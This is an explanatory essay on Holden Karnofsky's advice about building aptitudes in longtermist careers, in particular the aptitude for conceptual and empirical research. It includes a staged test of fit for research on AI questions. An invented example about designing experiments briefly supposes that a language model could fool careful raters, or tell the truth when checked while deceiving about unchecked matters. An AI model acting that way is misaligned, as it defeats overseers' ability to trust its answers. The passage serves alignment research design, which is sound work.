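# Holden Karnofsky on conceptual and empirical research aptitudes in longtermist careers

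## Choosing a career by aptitude

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends some to donors, and later helped lead Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. By 2021 his work there centred on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. On 4 June that year he published the essay *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. He wrote it for readers who accept longtermism but find it hard to act on in their careers, because few jobs aim directly at longtermist goals and most applicants will not get one.

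The best-known career advice for these readers came from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people find work with a large social benefit. Karnofsky says this advice tended to emphasise paths, which are career plans aimed at a particular role, often in a particular cause or organisation. A cause is a problem to work on, such as preventing pandemics or making AI safe. Karnofsky prefers to begin with aptitudes, by which he means clusters of skills that someone can build in many jobs and later apply to several causes. For example, a person can learn to manage projects at a software company and then manage them at a charity.

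Karnofsky lists nine aptitudes: building, running and boosting organisations; political and bureaucratic work; conceptual and empirical research on core longtermist topics; communication; entrepreneurship; community building; software engineering; information security; and academia. He admits that the last two are about as much career paths as aptitudes, and he can offer someone who wants to be an economics professor only the usual advice to get a doctorate in economics.

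### Why begin with the aptitude

Karnofsky's main argument is that almost any job teaches its holder something about an aptitude. Whether a job comes up in a given cause or on a given path is largely luck, so someone who aims at one may wait years without learning whether they would be good at it. For organisational work, he would look at raises, promotions and performance reviews, and above all at whether impressive close colleagues would give a glowing reference. In government, he thinks, peers can tell a newcomer after about a year whether they are advancing or stalling. A person who struggles as a junior official also learns something about their fit for bureaucratic work (how likely they are to excel at it if they put in the effort), though very little about whether pandemics are a good cause.

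A long plan gives much weaker feedback. Someone can do well in the first year of a 20-year plan and still know almost nothing about how year 15 will go. Karnofsky thinks most people's best guess about where they will be in ten years is wrong.

He illustrated the point with two hypothetical project managers in episode 110 of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, which Wiblin and Harris (2021) released that August. One hopes to pick up skills that will lead to a project management job at an effective altruist organisation. The other has no plan and is just trying to get good at project management and find out whether that is possible. Twenty years later, the effective altruist organisations do not need project managers, but an unusual new job has appeared, perhaps at an AI company with no ties to the movement, where a valued employee gets a voice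 in important decisions. In Karnofsky's telling, only the second manager spent those years on the right question, which was whether they were good at the work or should switch.

The story is a little unfair to the first manager, who has also spent 20 years managing projects and could presumably apply for the same unusual job. The two managers would act differently only if the work went badly, in which case the second would notice and try something else, while the first might keep going for the sake of the plan.

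In a January 2014 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on the importance of personal fit*, Karnofsky also argued that people get locked into roles more than into causes. A great salesperson at a tobacco company can become a fundraiser for a charity at any time, but would find it much harder to become great at another skill. The most important cause may also be different in ten years, so he would rather people choose a cause late, when they are at their peak and can see what needs doing.

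### Performance and importance

The case for choosing by aptitude depends largely on no aptitude being vastly more valuable than the others. Karnofsky writes in the post that "variance within aptitudes probably mostly swamps variance between them". He thinks an outstanding talent at any of the nine probably has enormous expected impact, and that someone barely holding on to a job, even a coveted one, has less than a strong performer elsewhere. This view draws on the idea that impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for most of the total. His example in 2014 was the agricultural scientist Norman Borlaug. Karnofsky suspects that hardly anyone would have picked agricultural research in advance as the most important cause, and Borlaug made it more important than anyone had thought it could be.

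To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that impact equals a field's importance multiplied by a person's performance in it, and that someone would perform at level 2 in field A and level 10 in field B.

| Invented case | Field A (more important) | Field B (better fit) | Higher impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is 3 times as important | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 | B |
| A is 10 times as important | 10 × 2 = 20 | 1 × 10 = 10 | A |
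| A is 3 times as important; the person has a one-in-four chance of reaching 10 in B, and otherwise reaches 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 4 = 4 (on average) | A |

The aptitude with the better fit is the better choice when the ratio between the two performances (5 in the first two rows) is larger than the ratio between the two importances. Karnofsky's claim therefore depends on the importances being fairly close, and he says they are for his nine aptitudes, which he calls "ballpark important". He does not extend this to every skill. When asked for a limit, he compared AI research with basketball. He would recommend AI research to almost anyone who wants a large impact, making an exception only for someone who would barely finish a doctorate but could be the best player in the professional league.

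People choose careers based on forecasts, as the third row shows. Karnofsky challenges those who favor choosing by cause on this point. He thinks the differences they can predict between causes usually don't outweigh the differences in how good they will be at the work, and are at best comparable. But the same question of prediction applies to fit. People differ enormously from one another in performance, but this does not show that one person's performance would differ enormously from field to field, and only differences between fields can help that person choose.

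Ben Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, raised a similar point in the 2014 interview. He had tried all three of the careers he was considering and thought he could get good at any of them, so asking which he would be best at had not helped. He added that the well-established predictors of success at work, such as IQ and conscientiousness, apply to most jobs. Karnofsky replied that general traits are probably just easier to study. He described himself as creative and not bothered by causing friction, but no diplomat, and his girlfriend as good at managing people but less likely to propose a totally new way of thinking. His reply is believable, but it falls well short of showing that the gaps are fivefold. Someone in Todd's position, with several options that seem to fit equally well, should choose the most important one.

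Karnofsky's rule of thumb is to do what you'll succeed at. His more formal version is to "minimize N", and a person's N for an aptitude is a count of everyone whose skill at it is more sought after than their own. The rule makes sense only when applied to a list of useful aptitudes, because on its own it would favour tiny fields, where even the third-best person in the world at something useless has an N of 2. Karnofsky also advises people to take their intuitions and feelings seriously, arguing that it takes years to become good enough to be professionally in demand and that people stick with work they enjoy.

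### Objections

The person in the toy example could also start in field B and move to field A later. Whether this is better than starting in A depends largely on how much of their skill transfers. If they reach level 10 in B and keep a level of 8 after the move, their impact is 3 × 8 = 24, higher than anything in the table. If they drop to level 2, their impact is 6, the same as if they had started in A, and they have lost the years they spent in B.

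Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for the 2021 podcast, doubted that aptitudes transfer so easily between fields. In areas like AI, biosecurity or international relations, he said, employers look for people who have experience with the problem and know others working on it. Karnofsky agreed for some aptitudes, such as policy advising, which eventually requires subject knowledge, though perhaps not in the first few years. But he said that managers often need much less of it, that many government roles let people move around within a broad area, and that some of the best AI scientists he knew had been biologists or physicists who caught up "frighteningly quickly". This last example may overstate how easy it is to switch, because the AI scientists he knows don't include the biologists who tried and failed.

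Wiblin also worried about people who will never be exceptional at anything. Such a person might be able to do good work on something important, yet commit to something unimportant because they are slightly better at it. They would then have neither an important field nor the rewards of being at the top. Karnofsky thought his reasoning "scales down okay", since being good beats being okay for much the same reasons that being amazing beats being great, but said he had not built a model. He also repeated that he was vouching only for the aptitudes on his list. His answer depends mostly on that restriction, because it excludes the unimportant work Wiblin described.

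He has two other safeguards against the same danger. First, once someone is very good at what they do and has stopped growing quickly, he starts to push them towards an important cause, which for him usually means AI. Second, he describes other ways to help for people whose skill never leads to such a job, such as donating, bringing longtermist ideas to the successful people they know, and staying ready to switch. He says staying ready is hard because it takes savings and a willingness to give up pay and status. He would often expect more from someone who stays ready and excels in an unrelated job than from someone struggling in a role that everyone in the movement admires.

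In the comments under the post, a reader named Linch objected that Karnofsky seemed to be recommending conventional success, and reported that more than 60% of the longtermists Linch knew with doctorates from top programmes regretted finishing them. Karnofsky replied that he meant things like promotions and good working relationships, not credentials, and that he is sceptical of advanced degrees by default. Linch also observed that some of the biggest successes, in early cryptocurrency trading and amateur pandemic forecasting, had come from short bursts of intense work by people willing to drop everything. Karnofsky agreed that this happens in new and neglected areas, and counted the AI safety research of the time among them. He still expected many of the best opportunities in a crisis to go to people who had spent years preparing, such as senior officials or those with long experience of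 large AI models.

The most damaging comment came from a reader who thought the essay had probably been bad for their plans. It had given them the idea that they could "sorta continue life as normal" with a slight emphasis on building aptitudes. They would rather have asked what needs to happen for the future to go well, then learned the skills that required. They conceded that aptitude-first advice might be safer for a broad audience, but thought it wrong for people prepared to take large risks, and they warned readers to be suspicious of advice that endorses what they already planned to do. The commenter had not reread the essay before commenting, and added that they might now be investing too little in their own skills.

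Karnofsky did not reply to this comment in the thread, but his remarks on the podcast partly support the reader's point. He said that on calls with people who ask for career advice, he often ends up giving them permission to do what they already wanted to do, and he thinks this is usually right. He has seen people force themselves into a job because they calculated that it had a high impact, burn out, and only then turn to something they could sustain, and he would like to help others avoid this. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether drifting or burning out is the more common mistake among longtermists, and neither side has counted how often each happens.

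### What the advice rests on

Karnofsky told Wiblin that it is hard for anyone to have justified empirical beliefs about career choice, and that his own views come mostly from looking at people he thinks are doing great things and asking how they got there. When Wiblin asked why he believes aptitudes are easier to judge than causes or paths, he said, "I'm not really sure why I think that, to be honest." He added that when he imagined himself as a young person with a 20-year plan, he could not see what he would be learning from year to year.

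Karnofsky's examples include himself and his wife, Daniela, who learned to manage people in technology companies before she moved into AI. Wiblin countered that he and many people he knew had taken jobs for the sake of impact very early and had done well. Karnofsky answered that they had also been excited by the work and had joined something small and growing, which his approach recommends too, so in many cases the distinction "dissolves". He may be right, but then their careers are not evidence for choosing by aptitude rather than by path, and neither are many of his own examples.

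Given this uncertainty, Karnofsky ends the essay by discouraging readers from "taking advice", by which he means making a radically different decision because of what they imagine a particular person would want them to do. He also says at the start that he has spent much less time on the subject than 80,000 Hours has, and that people should consult several frameworks.

A staff member at 80,000 Hours, whose approach Karnofsky was criticising, wrote in the comments that they accepted the vast majority of what he said about which talents to develop, but suspected that he put more weight on personal fit than they did. The same person thought the organisation's own broad career categories were too general and were often overshadowed by its list of priority paths. In February 2024, 80,000 Hours launched guides to eight kinds of skill. Its staff said in the announcement, *Our new series on building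 skills* (2024), that they broadly agreed with Karnofsky's post, which had partly inspired the decision to focus on skills.

This agreement is weaker support than an independent organisation's would be, because Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky worked, was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, as Wiblin told listeners at the start of the episode. But 80,000 Hours had been urging young people to build up skills and connections for years before the essay appeared, so deference to a funder is not the only explanation. Wiblin found it "slightly suspicious" that the two sides agreed on so much. Karnofsky's explanation was that people who trade general career advice seldom get specific enough to find out where they disagree.

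## What Karnofsky says about conceptual and empirical research

Karnofsky says he knows the research aptitude fairly well and warns that it is one of the hardest to succeed at. Its aim is to help reach correct conclusions on questions relevant to what effective altruists should do. Communicating those conclusions is a separate aptitude. At 80,000 Hours, for example, he counts as researchers the people who work out what advice to give, but not those who work out how to present it.

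Karnofsky offers six sets of sample questions, which he does not label as conceptual or empirical. One is about which causes are most promising, and includes the case for longtermism itself. It leans conceptual, meaning that it advances mainly by argument, definition and analysis, because no survey can settle how much weight people born in a thousand years deserve. Another is about what historical cases can teach about growing the effective altruist community. It leans empirical, because someone has to find the cases and establish what happened in them. A third is about reasonable probabilities for when transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did) will arrive, and for the size of various existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential. It requires both data on past trends and arguments about whether those trends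 will continue.

One of the six asks which jobs effective altruists should be most encouraged to aim for. That is odd given that two months later, in the Wiblin and Harris episode, he called career choice "not even a well-posed question" because the answer depends so much on who is asking.

Karnofsky discusses conceptual and empirical research under one heading in the post, with the same milestones and timetable for both. He distinguishes them only in a short note under his examples and in the subjects he suggests studying, so a philosopher and an economist would get nearly the same advice.

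### Two distinctions

In a note under the examples, Karnofsky distinguishes researchers who do mostly conceptual or philosophical work from those who do mostly empirical work. He also distinguishes those who concentrate on generating new hypotheses from those who concentrate on comparing options.

One of Karnofsky's examples, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, supported both conceptual and empirical work. Its *Research Scholars Programme* paid early-career researchers for two years. The programme's highlights include a conceptual report on a "parliamentary approach" to moral uncertainty, which depends on argument, and an empirical study that modelled measures against COVID-19 in 41 countries and could be overturned by better data.

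The other distinction, between raising new possibilities and answering well-posed questions, is independent of this one. Karnofsky's first examples are Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who both helped develop the case for prioritising existential risk. Much of that work consisted of raising possibilities that few people had considered. On the podcast, Karnofsky said that staff at his own organisation, Open Philanthropy, instead take a "big, hairy question" that is already well posed and answer it as rigorously as they can in the time they have.

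He seems to think that this second distinction matters more for how a career develops. When a reader asked in the comments what seniority looks like in this kind of work, Karnofsky guessed that people who answer questions improve more steadily than people who come up with totally original ideas. Those who improve can handle vaguer and more important questions, reach good answers faster, explain them better and perhaps train others. He expects some original thinkers to have their best insights early and then find it harder to innovate as their field matures.

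Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he was less excited about searching for an entirely new cause, since it would be hard to find one bigger than the development of AI. He would rather have creative people look for overlooked considerations within that cause. He also contrasted himself with people who trust philosophy much more than empirical evidence, although he does not steer readers towards the empirical side in the post.

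### What to study and where to work

Karnofsky thinks philosophy, mathematics, computer science and theoretical physics are especially promising for conceptual questions. For more empirical questions, he puts economics first because fluency with quantitative social science seems important, and says history and political science could also be useful. So "empirical" in the post mostly refers to social science rather than machine-learning experiments, its usual meaning in AI safety.

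He does not explain the conceptual list. Presumably these subjects train people to define terms precisely and notice gaps in long arguments. The name of a degree is only a rough guide to the kind of research it involves. The Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford group that studied how to do the most good, lists papers on population ethics and infinite populations under economics, alongside a study based on randomised training. An economics student could spend years proving theorems and rarely use data.

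Karnofsky also recommends jobs that involve difficult intellectual judgement calls and bets, preferably on large-scale topics. He mentions politics and "buy-side" finance, where firms try to predict markets. His own first job was at a company that made predictions about macroeconomic events. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had no particular reason for wanting to learn this, but that it later helped him start an organisation to answer "weird, hairy questions". An advantage he does not mention is that forecasters in these jobs find out who was right when a market moves or an election takes place, which rarely happens to someone estimating the odds of a catastrophe this century.

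The most direct route is a job at an organisation that studies the questions someone cares about, but Karnofsky's advice on where to look is now outdated. He suggested the Future of Humanity Institute for people who want to look for crucial considerations, meaning points that could overturn one's priorities. According to the institute, the university faculty it belonged to had frozen its hiring and fundraising from 2020, so it was already a poor prospect when the post appeared in June 2021. It closed on 16 April 2024. The institute also ran the scholars' programme that Karnofsky listed as a source of support for independent work. The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, although anyone can still critique its papers, as he recommends, or take a question from its research agendas.

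Open Philanthropy, the other employer he suggested, still operates but renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The Long-Term Future Fund, which he listed as a funder of independent research, is closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, written by one of the fund's managers, explains that the managers are stepping back and a separate team will run a successor, which will make small grants to individuals and take applications at any time. The forum entry *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) says the successor will focus on AI safety and governance, along with supporting work such as forecasting. The old fund had a broader remit but already gave mostly to work on AI risk, so someone who wants a grant to study nuclear winter has probably lost less than the narrower remit suggests.

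Karnofsky thinks grantmaking roles at Open Philanthropy can count as research too. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* questions whether full-time grantmaking develops deep views, because grantmakers spend little time doing technical work or building organisations, and few understand any area deeply without many years of earlier experience in it. The fund manager who wrote it was explaining a decision to leave, so had reason to dwell on the drawbacks. But if the point is right, grantmaking suits people who have already done research better than people who hope to learn it on the job.

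### Trying it alone

Karnofsky believes that this work currently takes a lot of self-direction wherever someone does it, so working alone is a reasonable test. The Future of Humanity Institute similarly warned applicants that its programme might not suit people who prefer detailed management, though it offered scholars a personal adviser and optional six-week projects under a supervisor. Given the difficulty, Karnofsky suggests that people start by seeing whether the work is enjoyable, interesting or useful, rather than by pushing for a job.

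Karnofsky's basic method is to choose a question and study it in great depth until one has an inside view, which is a view formed from one's own reasoning rather than from what others believe. One then writes it up so that readers can see what supports each conclusion, and posts it somewhere like the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong, a site for discussing rationality and AI. After that, one discusses it with whoever responds.

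A beginner could closely review an influential text, such as a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, or a recent forum post. Karnofsky also suggests easier exercises, including making forecasts and explaining them, checking GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, and reviewing the academic literature on a medical question that interests them. Critiquing a philosophical essay is mostly practice in argument, while checking a cost-effectiveness analysis requires deciding which data to believe, so someone unsure which kind of research suits them could try one of each.

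Karnofsky does not think beginners need to be original. In his experience, people who write up even a widely accepted view in detail often find that they are confused about part of it. They can learn a lot that way, or notice a point that others have underrated.

The main practical danger is that a question can turn out to be larger than it first looked. Karnofsky's example is "What are the odds of nuclear winter this century?", which depends on many other questions. He names three, which call for different kinds of work.

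| Sub-question | What data can contribute | What argument must contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be a nuclear war at all? | Little, because states have used nuclear weapons in only one war | Most of the answer, such as how to interpret near misses and whether deterrence will last |
| How much particulate matter does a typical weapon put into the air? | Most of the answer, from physical measurements and models | Assumptions about which targets states would choose |
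| Might states deploy bigger weapons, and how much bigger? | The size of existing weapons | What states would want to build later in the century |

Someone also has to define nuclear winter, which is conceptual work, before any of the numbers mean much.

Karnofsky says it can be very hard to stay with the broad question while giving each part a reasonable amount of attention, and that switching to narrower and narrower sub-questions could make the work more tractable. But the tractable part may not be the one that matters most. For example, the chance of nuclear winter is the chance of a nuclear war multiplied by the chance that such a war causes a winter. If good data narrow the second number to between 20% and 40%, but reasonable people still put the first anywhere from 2% to 40%, the chance of nuclear winter is between 0.4% and 16%. The top of that range is 40 times the bottom, and knowing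 the second number exactly would only reduce this to 20 times. A researcher who studies only the second number may do excellent work and barely change the overall estimate.

When one part of a research project keeps growing, it sometimes deserves to become the focus. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but its chapter on AI grew too large. That chapter became *Superintelligence*, published in 2014.

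### The milestones and the timetable

Karnofsky gives four milestones, or observable results that suggest someone is on track:

1. They are successfully devoting time to the work and producing content.
2. In their own judgement, they have made and explained several points about crucial longtermist topics that are new, valid and of more than trivial importance.
3. Feedback suggests that at least several other people agree, and these are people whose judgement they respect and who have thought seriously about the topics.
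4. They are making connections with others interested in the topics that seem likely to lead to funding or jobs.

He expects the first to be the hardest for many people. The second is slightly at odds with his advice not to worry about originality, but the two are compatible if new points tend to come from careful work on old ones.

Karnofsky's "very rough impression/guess" is that someone who is an excellent fit for the work should mostly reach these milestones after a year of full-time independent effort, or after two to three years at one day a week. The part-time route adds up to only 0.4 to 0.6 of a full-time year. He attributes the difference to "background processing", meaning that ideas develop while the researcher is doing something else. For the two estimates to match, an hour of part-time work would have to produce as much progress as about 1.7 to 2.5 hours of full-time work.

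Another part of the explanation for this large bonus may be that a full-time year contains fewer hours of research than it appears to. Karnofsky says that even people who are a great fit will often struggle to focus and put in less time than they intended, and that he allowed for this in his timetable. Someone who can manage only a few good hours a week will not get five times as much done by quitting a job to have five free days. In any case, the part-time version is much cheaper for people who would otherwise give up a salary.

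Karnofsky starts the clock when someone sets aside time and intends to begin, not when they first get something done. So someone who spends six months of a full-time year failing to write has used half the year, and has learned something about their fit. He told the reader who asked about seniority that a year is probably enough to see signs of promise, but that fulfilling one's potential could take much longer.

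### Who judges the work

Anyone can observe whether a researcher is producing content. The other milestones depend on opinion, starting with the researcher's own. People with bad ideas often think they have made important new points, so most of the correction has to come from others. But researchers decide whose judgement to respect, and they are likely to respect people who reason as they do. If a small community shares a mistaken assumption, everyone whose judgement the researcher respects may praise a post that builds on it.

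Funding and jobs do not solve this, because the same people often control them. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that Open Philanthropy's power as a funder had made it hard for him to interact with people in the community at all. Commenting on the announcement that the Long-Term Future Fund was closing, one reader said that in such a small field, many grants will go to the grantmakers' friends and former colleagues.

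Karnofsky partly anticipates the problem. He says that useful connections need not come from the leading organisations, and that there may be a "dissident" dynamic in which those organisations seem uninterested or defensive while others notice this and offer help. The milestones therefore do not simply reward agreement with the largest employers. But a mistaken critic can also find supporters, so having support does not show which dissidents are right.

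Empirical work should suffer less from this, though Karnofsky does not make that argument. Someone who disagrees with the researcher's worldview can rerun the analysis or collect new data, and the result may show that the researcher was wrong. An outsider can check whether the conclusion of a philosophical argument follows from its premises, but people who disagree about the premises may never find anything that settles the matter. Mathematics is an exception among conceptual fields because an outsider can check a proof.

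This advantage depends on how much data there is. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that academic fields learn a fair amount when they have plenty of data and many independent trials. In macroeconomics, researchers fit their theories too closely to a limited number of business cycles. He was even more pessimistic about learning from history what makes the long-run future go better, because history offers perhaps three broad eras and very little data from before the last few hundred years. Many longtermist questions are more like this one than like a medical trial. Readers have almost as much freedom to interpret a chart of three eras as they do a philosophical argument, even though the chart may look more objective.

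Forecasting is the best remedy Karnofsky suggests, though he offers it only as a beginner's exercise. A conceptual researcher can make predictions that resolve within months and check how they turn out. This would reveal overconfidence, which praise from friends cannot do, though it would not verify a claim about the next thousand years.

### Conventional success

Commenters on the post also disagreed about whether a good academic record is evidence of fit. Linch reported that, besides the 60% who regretted their doctorates, more than 80% of those with medical degrees regretted them. One of several ways Linch suggested to reconcile this with Karnofsky's advice was that these people often do conceptual and empirical research on longtermist topics, where conventional success is a weaker signal than for other aptitudes.

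The percentages are one person's impressions of their acquaintances, and Linch suspected that longtermists outside the San Francisco Bay Area might value a doctorate more. The percentages also measure regret, which is not quite the same as the degree being a weak signal of research ability. Someone can regret the five years they spent on a doctorate even though finishing it showed that they were good at research.

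Karnofsky replied that he had called conventional success an important early sign for many of the aptitudes, not all of them, and that he had mentioned advanced degrees in research as a possibility without particularly recommending them. His milestones support this, since none of them requires a degree, a publication or a promotion. He and Linch therefore disagree about research much less than they appear to in their exchange. Max Daniel, another commenter, thought that a doctorate could be good training when it keeps someone near the limits of what they can do, but that some students end up with a poor adviser or practise too narrow a set of skills.

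The early history of the Future of Humanity Institute supports Linch's explanation better than the percentages do. Sandberg says the institute produced 40 journal papers and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. It had only three salaried researchers besides its director then, and they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. Sandberg says much of the research was significant, but some may have been on less relevant topics, to pay the bills and fit in with the university. A reader of the publication list could have seen that the staff were capable academics, but would have found it harder to tell which papers they wrote because the questions mattered.

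## A staged test of fit for open-ended questions

Someone using the 2021 milestones may need a year to find out whether they are on track. Karnofsky offered a quicker test in his post *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (24 February 2022), and someone badly suited to the work might find that out in a few minutes. The post's title refers to his argument that AI could make this the most important century in human history.

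The post lists 11 questions about how to make the arrival of transformative AI go well. Some are about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Others are about strategy, such as how a company or government should behave when it is close to building transformative AI, or about how quickly AI will change the world. Karnofsky chose questions whose answers would change how people spend money. He writes that funders could spend a great deal on persuading people to coordinate if there were good arguments that alignment is very hard, or on speeding up the developers most likely to make wise decisions if there were good arguments that it is not.

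Karnofsky calls most of the questions vague, open-ended and "generally intimidating". He estimated that fewer than 20 people in total worked full-time on such questions at organisations with more than one person, and he found it harder to say how many worked alone.

Karnofsky thinks the vast majority of people are not a fit for this work, but he doesn't think inexperience is the main reason. He thought the field was so new that a highly talented and dedicated generalist who knew no computer science could, within a year, become one of the 25 people with the broadest knowledge of AI alignment. He meant understanding many research agendas and the arguments for them, rather than being able to carry one out. He was also comparing the newcomer with the field of early 2022, which he expected to improve during the year.

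One commenter thought a year was far too short, because alignment researchers also need to understand how people make AI more capable. Another asked whether the governance questions require experience inside the relevant institutions. Karnofsky accepted that people can test their fit without much experience but would still benefit from experience when doing the work. He thought some exposure to these institutions was important, even if only through conversations with insiders, but that working inside one for several years might not be necessary.

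### The six stages

The reader picks one question and continues until they reach a stage they cannot pass.

| Stage | What it asks | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Picture the work | Imagine having basic background and a free day tomorrow. Could you work on the question for most of it? | You have no idea what steps you would take |
| 2. Get up to speed | Read enough to start thinking and writing about the question, which is far less than everything relevant | You find the reading aversive, get nowhere with key texts after several tries, or keep reading more without getting closer to starting |
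| 3. Work for one free day | Do at least two hours of solid, focused work and end the day a little further along | The first day and another couple of tries all fall short |
| 4. Work for four weeks | Do about 60 hours of focused work and begin to feel that you can do it and are making progress | You fall well short of the hours, or don't feel this |
| 5. Work for several months | Produce a rough draft that could go on the Effective Altruism Forum and argues for a useful, non-trivial point | Karnofsky gives no rule |
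| 6. Get feedback | Find out what others in the community think | Karnofsky gives no rule, and says only that feedback is some evidence of fit |

Karnofsky expects most people to stop somewhere in the first three stages, none of which requires leaving a job. The reading takes longest, but people can do it in the evenings, and he thinks it is probably useful whatever happens next. The four-week stage is the first that could cost someone much income, and he invited people who needed help with it to contact Open Philanthropy.

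The 60 hours come from a footnote, which assumes three hours a day, five days a week, for four weeks. Karnofsky considers four focused hours a pretty good day for a newcomer and two a lower-end day. He would also accept uneven hours, such as four hours a week for three weeks followed by seven hours a day for seven days, which makes 61. The standard rises between the third and fourth stages, because someone who managed exactly two hours every working day would pass the one-day test but finish the four weeks with 40 hours, a third short.

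### How the daily work goes

The work is less pleasant than reading, so two hours in a whole free day is more demanding than it sounds. In *Learning By Writing*, an essay from the same week, Karnofsky recommends organising an investigation around writing. He reads the one to three most prominent pieces on each side of a claim, then writes down and defends a hypothesis long before he feels qualified to have one. He lists its weaknesses, reads whatever seems most likely to change his mind, and revises the hypothesis or switches sides. He repeats this until he can no longer easily find flaws in his own case, then shows it to other people.

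Karnofsky once began with the hypothesis that human life had steadily improved throughout history. He soon tried arguing nearly the reverse, that hunter-gatherers had got important things right and agriculture had ruined them, and he now thinks both versions are wrong. But writing down the first one showed him which evidence to examine. He already had a huge number of charts covering the last few hundred years, so studying one closely would have changed little, while he had barely looked at the evidence about hunter-gatherers. The second stage requires so little reading for the same reason.

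Karnofsky's *The Wicked Problem Experience*, which followed in March 2022, describes how this can go wrong. He calls a problem wicked when it is vaguely defined, with no clear goal and no clear way to tell when he has reached it. His example is a page he tried to write in 2007 to explain what GiveWell's recommendations meant. In his first draft, he presented the top charity as the one that saved the most lives per dollar, a claim he could not defend. In the next, he called the choice largely arbitrary, which was defensible but gave nobody a reason to read the page.

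He then decided to say that the top charities had verifiable evidence of impact. To make sure that other charities did not, he started checking the websites of 48 that had ignored GiveWell's emails. He got through six in the first hour and expected to finish in eight hours. He recalls, perhaps inaccurately, that about three weeks later he was 60% of the way through and wondering who would care what he thought. He now believes he should have avoided much of this extra work by reframing the claim.

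A newcomer in the same position three weeks into the fourth stage could easily conclude that they were unsuited to the work. Karnofsky had no mentors or reviewers to tell him otherwise. He describes the finished product as "pretty bad", and a few years later GiveWell had entirely different top charities.

### An invented example

Suppose Ines, who evaluates school programmes for a city government, picks the question of which experimental results should substantially change people's views about how hard AI alignment will be. She has never worked on AI, but she has often had to judge what a test score shows about a school. She can picture herself proposing an experiment and looking for its flaws, so she passes the first stage. She then spends six weeks of evenings reading about how developers train AI models and why a model might seem safe without being safe. She stops when she can write a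 one-page explanation of the problem.

On her free day, Ines begins with a naive experiment that Karnofsky suggests as a starting point. Developers train a language model to give answers that hurried human raters consider helpful, honest and harmless, and then more careful raters check the answers. If they also approve, this is some evidence that the model has learned to be honest and not just to impress people. Ines sees that a model able to fool the careful raters would also pass. She drafts a second version that uses questions whose answers the experimenters know but the raters don't, and tests whether the model answers truthfully even when a plausible falsehood would have pleased the raters. By evening, after two and a half hours of work, she has one rejected experiment and one doubtful one, which is enough to continue.

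She takes four weeks of unpaid leave, works nine focused hours in the first week and 21 in the last, and finishes with 61. Most of this time goes on working out what each result would mean. Suppose she starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance that alignment is very hard, and makes these guesses:

| Experiment | Chance of a good result if alignment is very hard | Chance of a good result if it is not | Her estimate that it is very hard, after a good result |
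|---|---|---|---|
| Careful raters check the answers | 80% | 90% | 47% |
| Experimenters check against known answers | 30% | 90% | 25% |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the sum of the first two, because she began at even odds. The second experiment looks much more informative, but that depends on her being right about the 30%. A pessimist could reply that a model might tell the truth when people can check and still deceive them about things nobody can check. The pessimist would then change the 30% to 80% as well, and a good result would barely change their mind.

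People disagree about how much good results with current models show about later systems. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that researchers can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly, so they have not really faced the problem of overseeing systems smarter than they are. If so, good results today may be weak evidence about later systems.

The question is therefore conceptual, even though its answer is a list of experiments. Ines has to argue about what a result would show before anyone has a reason to run the experiment, and she doesn't have to train a model herself. Karnofsky would count it as progress if someone described even an unrealistic result that optimists and pessimists agreed would change their views substantially. Other people could then run the experiment or, if AI was not yet capable enough, forecast the result.

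Over the next few months, Ines has the same problem Karnofsky had in 2007. She cannot show that no experiment on current models is informative, and the weaker claim that experiments have limitations is too obvious to need arguing. Her eventual draft argues that approval from careful raters means little unless the experimenters have another way of knowing the truth. When she finally shows it to a machine-learning researcher, she may learn in ten minutes that someone has already run her second experiment.

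### What the test can miss

Ines could have had that conversation after her first free day. *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, by Luke Muehlhauser, then Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy, covers the same kind of research and recommends showing rough drafts to people early, especially those who have succeeded at such work. Muehlhauser notes that some won't have time, but they can easily say so. Karnofsky's test puts feedback last, so a person with plenty of energy and bad ideas could pass the first five stages.

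This order seems odd given Karnofsky's advice in *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems* that the ideal is to work with someone experienced who is engaged in the topic, and to interrupt them constantly with doubts. At GiveWell, this person was his co-founder Elie Hassenfeld. Karnofsky estimates he ended up about three times as thorough as Hassenfeld wanted and a third as thorough as he had planned, so their initial preferences differed by a factor of roughly nine. Someone who takes the test alone may fail because they lack such a partner.

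In the same essay, Karnofsky writes that when he drafts a 15-page document, he often spends four hours failing to write the first paragraph. He also recommends the attitude of a researcher who clears a day for a project, plays video games for nine hours and feels on track because earlier projects went the same way. Judged on that day alone, the researcher would fail the third stage, and a beginner who had a similar day would have no earlier projects to compare it with.

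His partial answer is to let people try again. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone well suited to the work manages two focused hours on half of their free days. They would fail a single attempt half the time, but would fail three independent attempts only one time in eight. An unsuited person who manages this on one free day in ten would pass 27% of the time instead of 10%, but would probably fail the four-week stage. This seems a good trade, since someone who wrongly stops may never come back.

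Karnofsky also says that people might try several questions before giving up, which helps those who chose a bad one. Neither suggestion helps people much if they need a colleague to work well. If someone has a productive day 5% of the time alone and 80% of the time with a colleague, three solo attempts will all fail about 86% of the time.

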